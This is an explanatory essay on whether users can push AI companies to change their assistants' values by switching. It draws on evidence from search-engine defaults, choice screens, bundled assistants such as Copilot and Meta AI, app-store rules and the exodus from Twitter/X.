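Switching search engines is easy. Rivals are free, users can reach them by typing their names, and there are no stored conversations to move. Yet Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. It also pays $26 billion a year to be the default, the option people get without choosing, on browsers and Android phones. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search. Google says people use it because it is better. The disagreement matters for AI assistants because a company whose users never decided to stay can give its assistant values they dislike and lose few of them.

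### An experiment with Google and Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested both explanations on American desktop users in the spring of 2024. A browser extension recorded the searches of 2,354 people, of whom 1,461 stayed for two months and met the conditions for the final analysis. Almost all of them (96%) mainly used Google. The researchers assigned these Google users at random to four groups:

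- The control group learned how to change their bookmarks, which has no bearing on search.
- The active-choice group had to name the search engine they wanted as their default, and then received step-by-step help in setting it.
- The default-change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change back.
- The paid-switch group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. At the end they had to choose a default, with the same help as the active-choice group.

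Making people choose a search engine had almost no effect on which one they used. Only 1.2% of Google users who had to choose switched to Bing. Among the few participants who had started with Bing, 14% switched to Google, so requiring a choice on every computer might even help Google, the market leader.

Far more people switched when they were paid to use Bing. Bing's share of searches during the two weeks was 31% among those offered $1, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. Many Google users were therefore close to indifferent, while others wouldn't leave for $25. When the payments stopped and users chose again, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. The people who had switched differed from the active-choice group only in having used Bing. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

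In the default-change group, 81% took the $10. Among those who did, Bing had 66% of searches after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When asked why they still used it, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

### Inattention and inexperience

Allcott and colleagues built a model to separate the possible reasons for Google's lead. In the model, the share of people who leave their default is

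(1 − φ) × S

where φ is the share who never reconsider their search engine, and S is the share who believe the rival is better by enough to repay the effort of switching. S can be small because the rival really is worse, because people wrongly think it is, or because switching is a nuisance.

Changing search engines turned out to be very little trouble. If awkward settings had been keeping people from using Bing, the active-choice group's step-by-step help would have let them switch, but hardly anyone did. The researchers estimated the cost of switching at less than half a cent per fortnight.

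Inattention was a bigger obstacle. A month into the experiment, Bing had about 40% of searches in the default-change group and 22% in the paid-switch group, even though the paid-switch group had been paid to use it for longer. Only the paid-switch group had since been required to choose a search engine again. The model's estimate, based on this gap, is that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, with an uncertainty range of 20% to 41%. These users keep their current search engine even if they would strongly prefer another.

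Some people don't know which search engine they're using. Google's own research found in 2020 that most Americans who searched from the bar in Apple's Safari browser didn't realise they were using Google, according to DuckDuckGo's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Duck Duck Go, Inc. in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees/Cross-Appellants* (2026). In another study it cites, nearly half the participants didn't notice when their iPhones switched from Google to Bing. DuckDuckGo competes with Google and has an interest in the case, but both findings come from the trial record.

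Inattention still explains less than inexperience does. In the model, removing both inattention and switching costs would raise Bing's share among users of Google's Chrome browser from 1.3% to 2.7%. If those users also knew from experience what Bing was like, its share would be 18%. The default keeps people from trying a rival, and people who haven't tried one see no reason to change the default. Google's defence is also partly right, since it would keep about three-quarters of American desktop searches even without these obstacles.

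Even when switching is easy, a default can also matter because search engines improve with use and the one with the most users pulls ahead (Hovenkamp 2024, *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*). This effect appears modest. Using Bing's internal records, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, with almost no effect on market shares. They regard this part of their analysis as more speculative than the rest.

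### What happened when the results got worse

For half of the Google users offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, putting the best links at the bottom of each page. People noticed, and their clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points. The reversal also erased about 70% of the improvement in their opinion of Bing.

Few of them acted on it. After the two weeks, Bing's share was only 3.4 points lower than among people who had seen normal results, meaning that roughly one in ten of those who would otherwise have stayed had left. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to about nine points. Inattention can't explain the weak response, because the researchers had just made these users choose. Google's internal experiments had similar results, and the court concluded that Google could make its search significantly worse without losing significant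 revenue.

This makes it less likely that consumer choice can discipline the values AI assistants are given. Making an assistant slightly more evasive is a subtler change than reversing the order of search results, so fewer people will notice it.

The experiment was limited to desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and they took surveys for money, which may make them unusually responsive to $10. Microsoft, which owns Bing, supplied data. Three of the five researchers had worked for Microsoft's research arm, and a fourth had consulted for Google.

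### Choice screens and who sees them

European regulators have tried something like the active-choice treatment on whole countries. A choice screen makes the user pick among competing services instead of receiving a default. From March 2020, new Android phones in the EU showed a choice screen for search engines during set-up, and rivals bid at auction for the places beside Google, PYMNTS reported. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) estimate that the screen reduced Google's market share by less than one percentage point. They also found no visible change after Google made the places free in September 2021.

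DuckDuckGo had expected a much larger effect. After testing a menu on 9,000 people in three countries, it forecast in *Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%* that Google's mobile share would drop at once by 16–22% if every smartphone user saw the menu. The real screen reached only buyers of new phones. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, offers another reason why results fall short of such forecasts, which is that people in a paid study give a menu far more attention than they would while setting up a phone.

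Google lost more than ten percentage points of market share in Russia and Turkey, where regulators didn't rely only on users to choose a search engine. Russia made Google end its exclusive deals with phone makers, and its choice screen offered only two alternatives to Google, both Russian. Turkey had no choice screen, but its regulator let phone makers pick another search engine, and Huawei made the Russian engine Yandex its default. Users then stayed with Yandex much as they had with Google.

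In March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act brought in new choice screens for search engines and browsers. Vasquez Duque compared EU countries with other rich countries and found that Google's search share fell by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8. An earlier EU screen, which Microsoft had to show Windows users in 2010, had reduced Internet Explorer's share by about two points. He concludes that most people who are shown a choice screen confirm the choice they had already made.

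A study of the same law's effect on a small competitor found very different results. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Mozilla's Firefox browser in the EU with its use in 43 other countries. From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones and iPads than it would have had without the law, and 12% more on Android.

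Who saw the screen explains much of the gap between 113% and 12%. Apple showed it to existing customers the first time they opened Safari after a software update, and later showed a revised version to those who still had Safari as their default. Firefox's use on Apple devices was about 59% above the expected level by the tenth month and about 98% above it by the thirteenth, when the revised screen had had time to spread.

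On Android, the screen appeared mainly on new or reset devices, and only if Chrome was the default. Akesson and colleagues cite a survey in which 36% of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If only those people saw the screen, the 12% overall rise would mean a rise of about 33% among them. Samsung makes about half of Europe's Android phones, and some of these don't have Chrome as the default. If no Samsung phone showed the screen, the rise among those who saw it would be about 68%. Both figures are well below 113%, perhaps because Apple's later version also put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen, while Android usually left Chrome there.

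Akesson's results and Vasquez Duque's conflict less than they seem to. Firefox has so few iPhone users that, like Claude during the boycott, it can grow fast with little effect on the market leader. Vasquez Duque's data also end in early 2025, before the largest gains. Mozilla employs two of the Firefox study's authors and supplied its data, which covered only Firefox's users and didn't show which browsers those users had switched from. DuckDuckGo told Britain's competition regulator that the iPhone screen had also boosted Chrome, so some of the people who left Safari went to Chrome.

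KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, sees a consensus that choice screens alone have failed to change market conditions in Europe. That seems fair for search, but a prominent and repeated choice screen for browsers helped at least one small competitor a good deal.

### Why a trial should come before the choice

When people choose a search engine on a set-up screen, they compare one they know with one they have only heard of. Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate a new browser that instead starts with Bing as its default and prompts the user to choose after two weeks.

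| Policy (simulated) | Chrome users on Google | Chrome users on Bing | Yearly gain or loss per Chrome user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google as default, as now | 98.7% | 1.3% | – |
| Choice screen at installation | 97.3% | 2.7% | +$0.08 |
| Bing as default, no screen | 54.2% | 45.8% | −$83.75 |
| Bing for two weeks, then a choice screen | 81.8% | 18.2% | +$0.07 |

Simply making Bing the default takes the most users from Google, but it does so by leaving inattentive people with a search engine they like less. Of every 100 Chrome users, about 82 would still prefer Google after trying Bing, and a third of those are persistently inattentive, so about 28 would be stuck on Bing. The delayed choice screen lets them switch back, while the roughly 18 who discover that they prefer Bing can stay with it. Across all desktop users, the delayed screen would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about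 as well off as before.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, proposed similar legally binding choice screens in January 2026 for search on Android phones and in Chrome, according to SCL's *CMA proposes package of measures to improve Google search services in UK*. Users would see the screens again each year and could try a search engine before confirming their choice. Google objected that the proposals together would tire and irritate users, and offered new screens during set-up and a single central setting instead. By mid-June, the law firm Steptoe reported, the CMA had imposed three other requirements on Google's search business but not the choice screens.

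### Search engines sold on privacy

Experiments with Bing can't show whether people would leave Google over values, because Bing isn't marketed as having different values. DuckDuckGo is a better test because its free search engine, launched in 2008, builds no profile of its users. DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, testified in 2023 that it had about 2.5% of the American market.

Far more people say they want private search than use DuckDuckGo. In the company's surveys, 30–40% of Americans strongly prefer private search, and about 40% name privacy as the factor most likely to make them switch, ahead of better results. Even using the 30% figure, only about one in twelve people who want private search seems to get it from DuckDuckGo. This comparison is rough because market share is measured in searches rather than people.

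Part of the gap may arise because people can tell a survey they care about privacy without having to act on it. Another part comes from confusion about private browsing. About 45% of Americans have used a browser's private mode, often because they mistakenly believe it makes their searches anonymous, so some of them think they already have what DuckDuckGo offers. DuckDuckGo mostly blames Google's default deals. It says a complete switch takes 30 to 50 steps across a typical person's devices, and that even its most enthusiastic users haven't changed every setting.

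The European evidence weakens that explanation. DuckDuckGo appeared on almost every country's free choice screen after September 2021, but Decarolis and colleagues found no gain in its share. DuckDuckGo says the early screens were badly designed, and that under the 2024 version its selection rate rose by about 40% in countries where it is as well known as in Britain. But earlier screens had moved only about 1% of users, so a 40% improvement would still leave the share who switch small.

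A choice screen also can't show whether people would keep a private search engine once they had used it. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) designed an experiment that could. It sets some participants' iPhones to DuckDuckGo, lets others choose from a list, and checks again after a delay. If people given DuckDuckGo by default keep it much more often than people who pick from the list, inertia or inexperience would be a better explanation than indifference to privacy.

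DuckDuckGo prompted somebody at Google to propose copying some of its privacy features. Google's then head of search, who called the company "ankle biters", testified that he rejected the idea because he lacked evidence that Google was losing searches to it. Google was evidently willing to consider whether it was losing users because of a rival's values, which is how market discipline is supposed to work, but too few people had left to give it a reason to change. It did agree to delete or anonymise browsing records from Chrome's private mode, but it did so to settle a class action.

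Users sometimes react when Google makes a visible change. In May 2026, Google announced that AI tools would replace its traditional list of links. DuckDuckGo's US app installs then averaged 18% higher over six days than in the week before, with a peak of 30%, The Next Web (2026) reported. Apptopia, an outside firm, estimated that daily downloads rose 29% in the US and 12% worldwide, according to Gadget Review's *DuckDuckGo Installs Surge 30% as Users Reject Google’s AI Search*. DuckDuckGo is small enough that a good week of installs takes little from Google, and these figures don't show how many new users stayed.

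For eighteen years, competition has therefore given privacy-minded people a search engine that suits them. That is much of what Inserra hopes for from the market, but competition has done little for people who stayed with Google.

### What carries over to assistants

Inexperience with rivals probably matters for AI assistants too. Few of ChatGPT's American mobile users also use Claude, so most may know it only by reputation, as Google's users know Bing. Trying a rival could change more minds about assistants than it did about search engines. Most people who tried Bing still preferred Google, whereas paying customers seem to have only weak preferences between AI companies.

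However, people learn from a trial only what they can notice. Someone who used another assistant for two weeks would learn how often it refuses, but not what the company does with their conversations. Similarly, people can use a browser's private mode for years and wrongly believe it makes them anonymous.

The 34% figure for inattention doesn't apply directly to AI assistants. Chrome's users got Google by default, while most of ChatGPT's users deliberately chose it at least once. Users of assistants that come with a phone or computer are less likely to have made such a choice. But even those who chose an assistant chose it as it was then. When a company changes its assistant's values in an update, everyone who isn't paying attention gets the new values by default.

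Unlike a page of links, assistants also talk to people. Users protested GPT-4o's removal much more strongly than people reacted to reversed search results, so consumers may find it easier to punish changes in personality than changes in search quality. Subtle changes, such as a slight political slant, are more like the search case.

Anthropic has a much larger share of its market than DuckDuckGo has of search, so OpenAI can hardly dismiss it as little used. But Google can tell fairly easily why people choose DuckDuckGo, because its main selling point is privacy. People choose Claude for many reasons, so a rival that loses users to it can't easily tell what it would have to match.

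## Assistants and app stores that come with the device

Bundling means supplying one product as part of another. Gemini comes with most Android phones, Copilot with Microsoft 365, Meta AI with WhatsApp and Siri with Apple's devices. A person who dislikes ChatGPT can delete it and lose nothing else, but to avoid Meta AI completely she would have to leave WhatsApp, where her family and others expect to reach her. She will do that only if her dislike of the assistant outweighs the value she gets from the rest of WhatsApp, and few people dislike an assistant that much. Most objectors will turn it off, if they can, or ignore it, and the company keeps them as customers either way.

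### Paying for Copilot to keep Word

Microsoft added Copilot to its household Office subscriptions in Australia in October 2024 and in other countries the following January, and raised the price. In Australia the Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179, according to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, by the consumer regulator ACCC. Existing subscribers could keep their old plan, renamed Classic, without Copilot and at the old price. Microsoft's two emails and its blog post about the change didn't mention this option. Subscribers found out about it only if they selected "Cancel subscription" and went on to the next page.

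In these circumstances, a renewal provides little evidence of how much a subscriber values Copilot. For example, three hypothetical subscribers might each be willing to pay up to A$200 a year for Word, Excel and the rest of the Personal plan, but value Copilot differently.

| Subscriber | Value of Copilot to her | Gain from the plan with Copilot (A$159) | Gain from the Classic plan (A$109) |
|---|---|---|---|
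| Ann | A$70 | A$111 | A$91 |
| Beth | A$10 | A$51 | A$91 |
| Carol | −A$20 | A$21 | A$91 |

If they know only about the plan with Copilot, all three renew, and Microsoft collects A$477. If they know about both plans, only Ann keeps Copilot, and Microsoft collects A$377. Carol would rather not have an assistant in her word processor, but she would cancel only if avoiding it were worth more than A$41 a year to her.

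The ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company misled about 2.7 million subscribers by hiding the cheaper Classic plan. If all of them had renewed at the higher price, Microsoft would have gained between A$108 million and A$135 million a year, but the real figure must be lower because some cancelled or found Classic. Microsoft later wrote to subscribers offering a refund to those who switched to Classic, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. The share who accepted would be a good measure of how many renewals had anything to do with wanting Copilot.

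Microsoft admits that its emails and first blog post left out the Classic plan. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Microsoft argues that software subscribers expect the product to change, and that Classic was a temporary offer to keep customers who were already leaving. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty persuading the court. The case is still before the Federal Court.

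Regulators in Britain and Italy have followed. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, reported that the Personal plan costs £84.99 a year in Britain with Copilot and £59.99 without, and that Microsoft moved customers to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a consumer protection case on 27 July 2026. It has made no finding and has promised an update by the end of the year, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). In June, the Italian Competition Authority announced an investigation, *PS13129* (2026), into whether Microsoft gave consumers enough information to decide about renewing. The CMA is also examining Microsoft's power in business software, including how the company bundles Windows, Teams and Copilot, according to Çıtak (2026), in *Microsoft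 faces UK investigation over software bundling practices*.

These consumer cases are about price and disclosure. Even if Microsoft loses all of them, it could keep selling Office with Copilot as long as it described the options clearly. But if the Classic plan were clearly described, customers could refuse the assistant simply by buying that plan, and their choice would show up in Microsoft's accounts.

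Getting that plan can take persistence. The software developer Michael Tsai has been trying to get it since January 2025 and recorded the results in *Opting Out of Microsoft 365’s Copilot AI* (2025). In November 2026 he cancelled, re-subscribed and cancelled again without seeing the Classic plan. Microsoft offered him two free months of Copilot instead. He is one customer, and some of his readers got the plan on their first attempt.

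Subscribers can also turn Copilot off inside the Office programs, although at first they could do so only in Word, and they still pay the higher price. Businesses have mostly bought Copilot separately, at about $30 a month per person, so their purchases suggest how many people would choose it on its own. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats among more than 450 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365, or about 3%. Households pay much less for Copilot, so more of them might want it, but there is no reason to think that nearly all of them do. *Microsoft 365 Consumer Subscriptions Are Transitioning to Shared AI Benefits* (Giret, 2026) reported that Microsoft extended the AI features to every member of a Family plan in October. More people will therefore have an assistant because a relative pays for Word.

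### An assistant inside a messenger

According to the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*, WhatsApp called Meta AI "entirely optional" when it added the assistant's blue circle to the main screen, although users couldn't remove it. In May 2026 most users still couldn't remove it but could mute it, according to the Swiss mobile operator yallo's *How to Disable Meta AI in WhatsApp* (2026). The digital rights group EFF describes a privacy setting that disables some of the assistant's features, but it is off by default and has to be turned on separately for each chat.

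Meta said in May 2025 that its assistant had a billion monthly users across its apps. That figure is weak evidence that people prefer the assistant, since WhatsApp alone has over 3 billion users and a person can open the assistant by accidentally tapping its icon.

The Italian Competition Authority opened its *A576* case in July 2025, initially over the concern that Meta might be "imposing" its assistant on WhatsApp users by pre-installing it. In October, Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp. Until then, people could message ChatGPT there as they would a friend, and OpenAI said more than 50 million had done so. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a competition law blog post, treats the ban as a separate offence from the pre-installation. Pre-installation harms users who want no assistant, while the ban harms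 those who want one with different values.

Regulators have acted mainly against the ban. In December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend it in Italy. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rivals across Europe for a fee, which the EU's competition commissioner considered too high for any of them to sustain (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The Italian authority closed its own case on 8 June because the Commission's investigation now covered Italy too (Armellini, 2026,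 *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*).

Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a service that ordinary businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals don't need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

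OpenAI hardly needs WhatsApp to reach people, since it had around 800 million weekly users when Meta announced the ban. The order matters more for small companies such as Luzia, a Spanish start-up whose assistant many people would never have downloaded as a separate app. These companies are also the most likely to serve minorities that a large company has no reason to please. But the order doesn't remove the blue circle, so it doesn't help people who want WhatsApp without an assistant.

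### Gemini, Siri and the phone makers

Android users can choose another default assistant in the settings, and many phones let them disable the Gemini app but not delete it. But rival assistants have been weaker than Gemini because they couldn't use some of the Android functions that Gemini uses. An assistant that can't send messages for its owner is a poor substitute for one that can, even if she prefers its values. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals equal access, with most of the changes due by August 2027, according to *Reaching tipping point*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld.

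Google's AI is harder to avoid in its search engine. Google introduced AI summaries above its search results in 2024 without a switch to turn them off, though people could filter each search to show only links. By July 2025 the summaries had 2 billion monthly users, most of whom had probably searched for something without seeking out an AI summary. Google doesn't report how many of the Gemini app's users got it with their phones.

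In the United States, the restrictions on Gemini come from the search monopoly case. Judge Amit Mehta feared that Google would secure its position in AI as it had in search, and in September 2025 he applied his remedies to both. Google can't sign exclusive deals for Gemini or require phone makers to install it to get Google's app store. It can't stop a phone maker that takes Gemini from also installing a rival. It can still pay for placement, as it had been paying Samsung since January 2025, but deals for default positions can last only a year. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android. Both sides have appealed.

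These remedies give the choice to Samsung and other phone makers, not to the people who buy the phones. That can change what people use, as it did in Turkey when Huawei made Yandex its default search engine. But a phone maker choosing between assistants will look at what each company pays and how well the software runs. It has little reason to care how an assistant discusses abortion unless its customers care about it.

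Siri is the oldest of these assistants, and Apple said in 2024 that people made 1.5 billion requests to it a day. Device owners can turn Siri off but not delete it. Since December 2024 Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT if the user agrees. A year later, to comply with a new law in Japan, Apple let iPhone owners there set the side button to open a rival assistant. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple still decides how Siri behaves, but someone who bought an iPhone to avoid Google's AI may end up using an assistant built on it.

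### Do people change phones over an app store's rules?

Device makers have set rules through app stores for longer than they have through assistants. Outside the EU and Japan, Apple's store is practically the only source of iPhone apps, so Apple decides whether iPhone owners can install pornography or gambling apps. An owner who objects can buy an Android phone.

Few people switch between Android and iPhone for any reason. In 2018 the survey firm Consumer Intelligence Research Partners found that 91% of Android users and 86% of iPhone users in the United States stayed with the same system when they replaced their phone. In its later surveys, the share who stayed has also been around 90% or higher. People replace their phones only every few years, so the share who switch in any one year is even smaller than these figures suggest.

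When the same firm asked people in 2023 why they had moved from Android to the iPhone, more than half mentioned problems with their old phone, such as its age. About a quarter wanted better features, and some wanted to be on the same messaging service as their friends. The app store's rules were not among the main reasons people gave. Sharing a messaging service with friends also makes an iPhone harder to leave. In emails that became public in a lawsuit, an Apple executive worried that an Android version of iMessage would make it easier for families with iPhones to give their children Android phones.

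Apple's removal of Parler tested whether a dispute about speech could change this. Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, was the most downloaded free iPhone app on the day Apple removed it, 9 January 2021. Apple said Parler had failed to control threats of violence after the attack on the US Capitol. Millions of people had accounts, and many of them were already angry with technology companies. Apple's iPhone revenue for January to March was $47.9 billion, up 66% on the year before, though a late iPhone launch and the pandemic explain much of that rise. A loss of 1% of customers would not show in the figure, so it rules out only a very large number of people leaving.

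Leaving Apple would also have achieved very little. Google had removed Parler from its own store the day before, and Amazon stopped hosting the network a day later. Android users could still install the app from elsewhere, but its servers no longer worked. Many users moved to other networks instead of switching phones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2023 that Parler's users became more active on other fringe networks, enough to offset the activity lost on Parler. Apple readmitted Parler in May 2021 after Parler agreed to hide more posts from iPhone users.

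In October 2025 Apple drew objections from the other side of politics when it removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after a demand from the US attorney general, Pam Bondi. The developer said the app had more than a million users. Apple's iPhone sales reached a record $85.3 billion the next quarter. Again, users would have gained little by switching to Android. Google had removed similar apps, and ICEBlock had no Android version because its developer believed he couldn't offer the same anonymity there. People who had already installed ICEBlock could keep it as long as they stayed on iPhone.

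Both cases fit Hirschman's warning about competitors that share a fault. They are weak evidence about what users would do if Apple banned an app they cared about and Google allowed it. Assistants differ more on some value choices than the two app stores did on Parler, so a person who leaves one has a better chance of finding what she wants.

### Other stores on the same phone

Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone owners install other app stores, so a European who dislikes Apple's rules no longer has to change phones. The main new stores are AltStore and one from Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Epic's mobile store had 29 million installations by the end of 2024, but that total includes Android phones worldwide. Setapp, a subscription store, closed its iPhone version in February 2026, blaming Apple's complicated and changing terms.

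The start was slow partly because Apple made installation tedious. Epic found that 65% of people who began to install its store on an iPhone gave up, and that this fell to about 25% after Apple reduced the number of steps in July 2025. Epic has fought Apple in court for years and has an interest in blaming it, but this is a large drop from removing a few screens. The shorter procedure affected people who had already decided what they wanted, unlike the help that Allcott and colleagues gave Google's users, which moved almost nobody to Bing.

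Even a little-used store can widen the choice of values. In February 2025 AltStore began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography, which Apple bans from its own store. Apple objected that such apps endangered children, but the law prevented it from blocking the app on those grounds. People who wanted the app could install it, while others could stay with Apple's store. Nothing suggests that Apple relaxed its own rules in response.

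### Asking people at the moment of use

Apple has also shown how many people will object to something if a company asks them. For years iPhone owners had to find the right setting to limit advertising tracking. Since April 2021, apps have had to get permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, through a prompt with buttons to allow or refuse it.

Most people refuse tracking, though the measured rate depends on who is counted. About a year after the change, the analytics firm Flurry counted everyone who used the apps in its sample and found that roughly 25% worldwide and 18% in the United States allowed tracking. Another firm, AppsFlyer, counted only people who had seen the question and found that about 46% agreed. The gap arises partly because iPhone owners can refuse tracking by all apps at once and never see the question. If both rates applied to the same people,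 just over half of them would have seen it. A third firm, Adjust, found that about 35% agreed in early 2025.

Meta estimated that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, or about 8% of that year's total. The users whose refusals caused the loss kept using Facebook and Instagram. They didn't have to find a better social network or persuade their friends to move, and Meta knew exactly what they objected to.

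The same approach could work for assistants. WhatsApp could ask each user once whether she wants Meta AI on her screen, and Microsoft could show both plans at renewal. An assistant could ask new users whether they prefer blunt criticism or encouragement. Each question would separate one choice about values from the rest of the product, so people could act on their opinion of the assistant without giving up a product they like, such as Word.

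However, choice screens for search engines are also questions inside a product, and most people who see one confirm what they already use. The tracking question is easier because people can judge tracking without trying it and see no downside to refusing. "Do you want this company to follow you?" is simpler to answer than "Would you prefer Bing?" By that standard, a question about whether to have an assistant at all should work well, but one about an assistant's political balance would work badly because few people could predict how the options would change the answers they get.

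Whoever writes the question also has a good deal of power over the result. Apple wrote this one, and the revenue at stake belonged to other companies. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for imposing the system in a way that burdened other companies more than itself, and the Italian authority fined it €98 million that December. Meta has no similar reason to invite people to remove its own assistant. Microsoft could have asked 2.7 million Australians to choose, but it showed the option it didn't want them to take only after they started to cancel. When a value choice earns a company money, people will probably be asked about it fairly only if a regulator or a rival with some control over the device steps in.

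Nor can a setting undo a decision that applies to everyone, such as the removal of ICEBlock.

### Users who want the store's rules

Apple tells its critics that its customers stay because they like a closed store. American courts partly accepted this in Epic's case against Apple. The trial judge in 2021 and an appeals court in 2023 both thought Apple's restrictions gave people a real choice between a more closed system and a more open one. Forcing Apple to become like Android could take away a product that many people had deliberately bought. Few Europeans have installed another store, as one would expect if they were content.

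One would also expect this if they had never heard of the alternatives, or had given up halfway through Apple's old installation procedure. Even a customer who chose the iPhone for its rules didn't choose each rule. She may have wanted Apple to keep out malware but been appalled when it removed ICEBlock. Her purchase covers both decisions, just as Carol's renewal covers both Word and Copilot.

A better version of Apple's argument is that some rules protect people only if apps can't escape them. If a social network left Apple's store for one that enforced Apple's tracking rules less strictly, users who liked the strict rules would have to accept the looser ones or lose the network. Giving app makers more choice would then leave those users with less. The fear is reasonable, but Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were all still in Apple's European store well over a year after the law took effect.

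The argument is weaker for most of an assistant's behaviour. One person can set her assistant to be blunt while her neighbour's stays gentle, and neither has to follow the other to a new store. The argument does apply when a permissive setting would harm someone else, as with fraudulent messages.

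## What social media moderation shows about leaving over rules

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and loosened its rules within weeks, letting thousands of suspended accounts return and ending enforcement of the ban on false claims about Covid. He renamed the service X the next year. Many users said they were leaving, and researchers could check how many did because most posts were public.

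### Who left Twitter, and for how long

*Environmental users abandoned Twitter after Musk takeover* (Chang, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023) followed 380,000 people who regularly posted about the environment. After six months, 52.5% of them were still active, compared with 79.4% of a group of 458,000 people who posted about politics, according to The New Daily's *Climate experts go cold on Elon Musk's X* (2023). If the share of political users who stopped posting was normal, the takeover led about 27 of every 100 environmental users to stop.

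That estimate could be wrong in either direction. BBC Science Focus' *Hundreds of thousands of environmentalists and academics leave Twitter after Musk takeover* explains that the political group had discussed the 2020 presidential campaign. The American midterm elections, twelve days after the sale, gave them a reason to keep posting, but some of them probably left because of Musk too. Pomona College's *Environmental Users Migrating Away from Elon Musk’s X Platform, Researchers Find* also defines an active user as someone who posted at least once in 15 days, so the study counted people who read Twitter daily without posting as gone.

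Many of those who wanted an alternative tried Mastodon, a network of separately run servers that each set their own moderation rules. Jeong, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon*, traced 10,011 people with accounts on both. Ten weeks after the sale, 55.8% were still active on Mastodon, meaning they had done something there since about 20 December. Few had given up Twitter. Over the ten weeks the group posted or reposted about 1.6 million times on Twitter and 1 million times on Mastodon.

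At first their use of Twitter fell as their use of Mastodon grew. From late November, more of them moved their attention back to Twitter than away from it, and Mastodon's numbers began to drop after Musk said he would step down as chief executive once he found a successor. People who often used hashtags such as #RipTwitter were no more likely than others to stay on Mastodon. Those who stayed tended to post a lot and to talk with people on many different servers. Jeong and colleagues could study only people whose accounts on both services still worked, so they missed anyone who had deleted their Twitter account. But they dropped only 266 people, fewer than 3%, because an account was inaccessible.

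A later and larger move was to Bluesky, which resembles Twitter more closely and opened to the public in February 2024. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026) matched 276,431 scholars on Twitter to a list of all 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. By December 2024, 18% of the scholars had joined Bluesky, and the share ranged from 13% in medicine to 31% in the arts and humanities. Most of those who joined also kept X.

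| Scholars' X accounts in early 2025 | Joined Bluesky (about 49,500) | Did not join (about 227,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | 18.6% | 11.5% |
| Inactive | 17.9% | 31.4% |

These percentages imply that about 35,000 scholars' X accounts were gone, and that some 26,000 of those scholars had never joined Bluesky. Some had probably retired or lost interest, and the matching will have missed a few Bluesky accounts. Even so, counting Bluesky's new users would have missed most departures from X. If the scholars who joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts at the same rate as those who didn't, about 3,500 fewer accounts would have gone, or 1.3% of the whole sample.

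### How one person's move affected another's

Friends often leave a service at about the same time, but that doesn't prove they influenced each other. They may be alike and read the same news. To get around this problem, Quelle and colleagues used a Brazilian court's suspension of X throughout Brazil on 30 August 2024. About 7% of the Brazilian scholars they studied joined Bluesky in the next 30 days, compared with 0.37% of scholars overall.

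The ban pushed some Brazilian users of X onto Bluesky, but their contacts abroad could still use X. The researchers therefore compared scholars outside Brazil who followed several Brazilians with scholars who followed none. The two groups had joined Bluesky at similar rates before the ban. Afterwards, those with the most Brazilian contacts were over 7% more likely to join, and two-thirds of the increase came in the first week.

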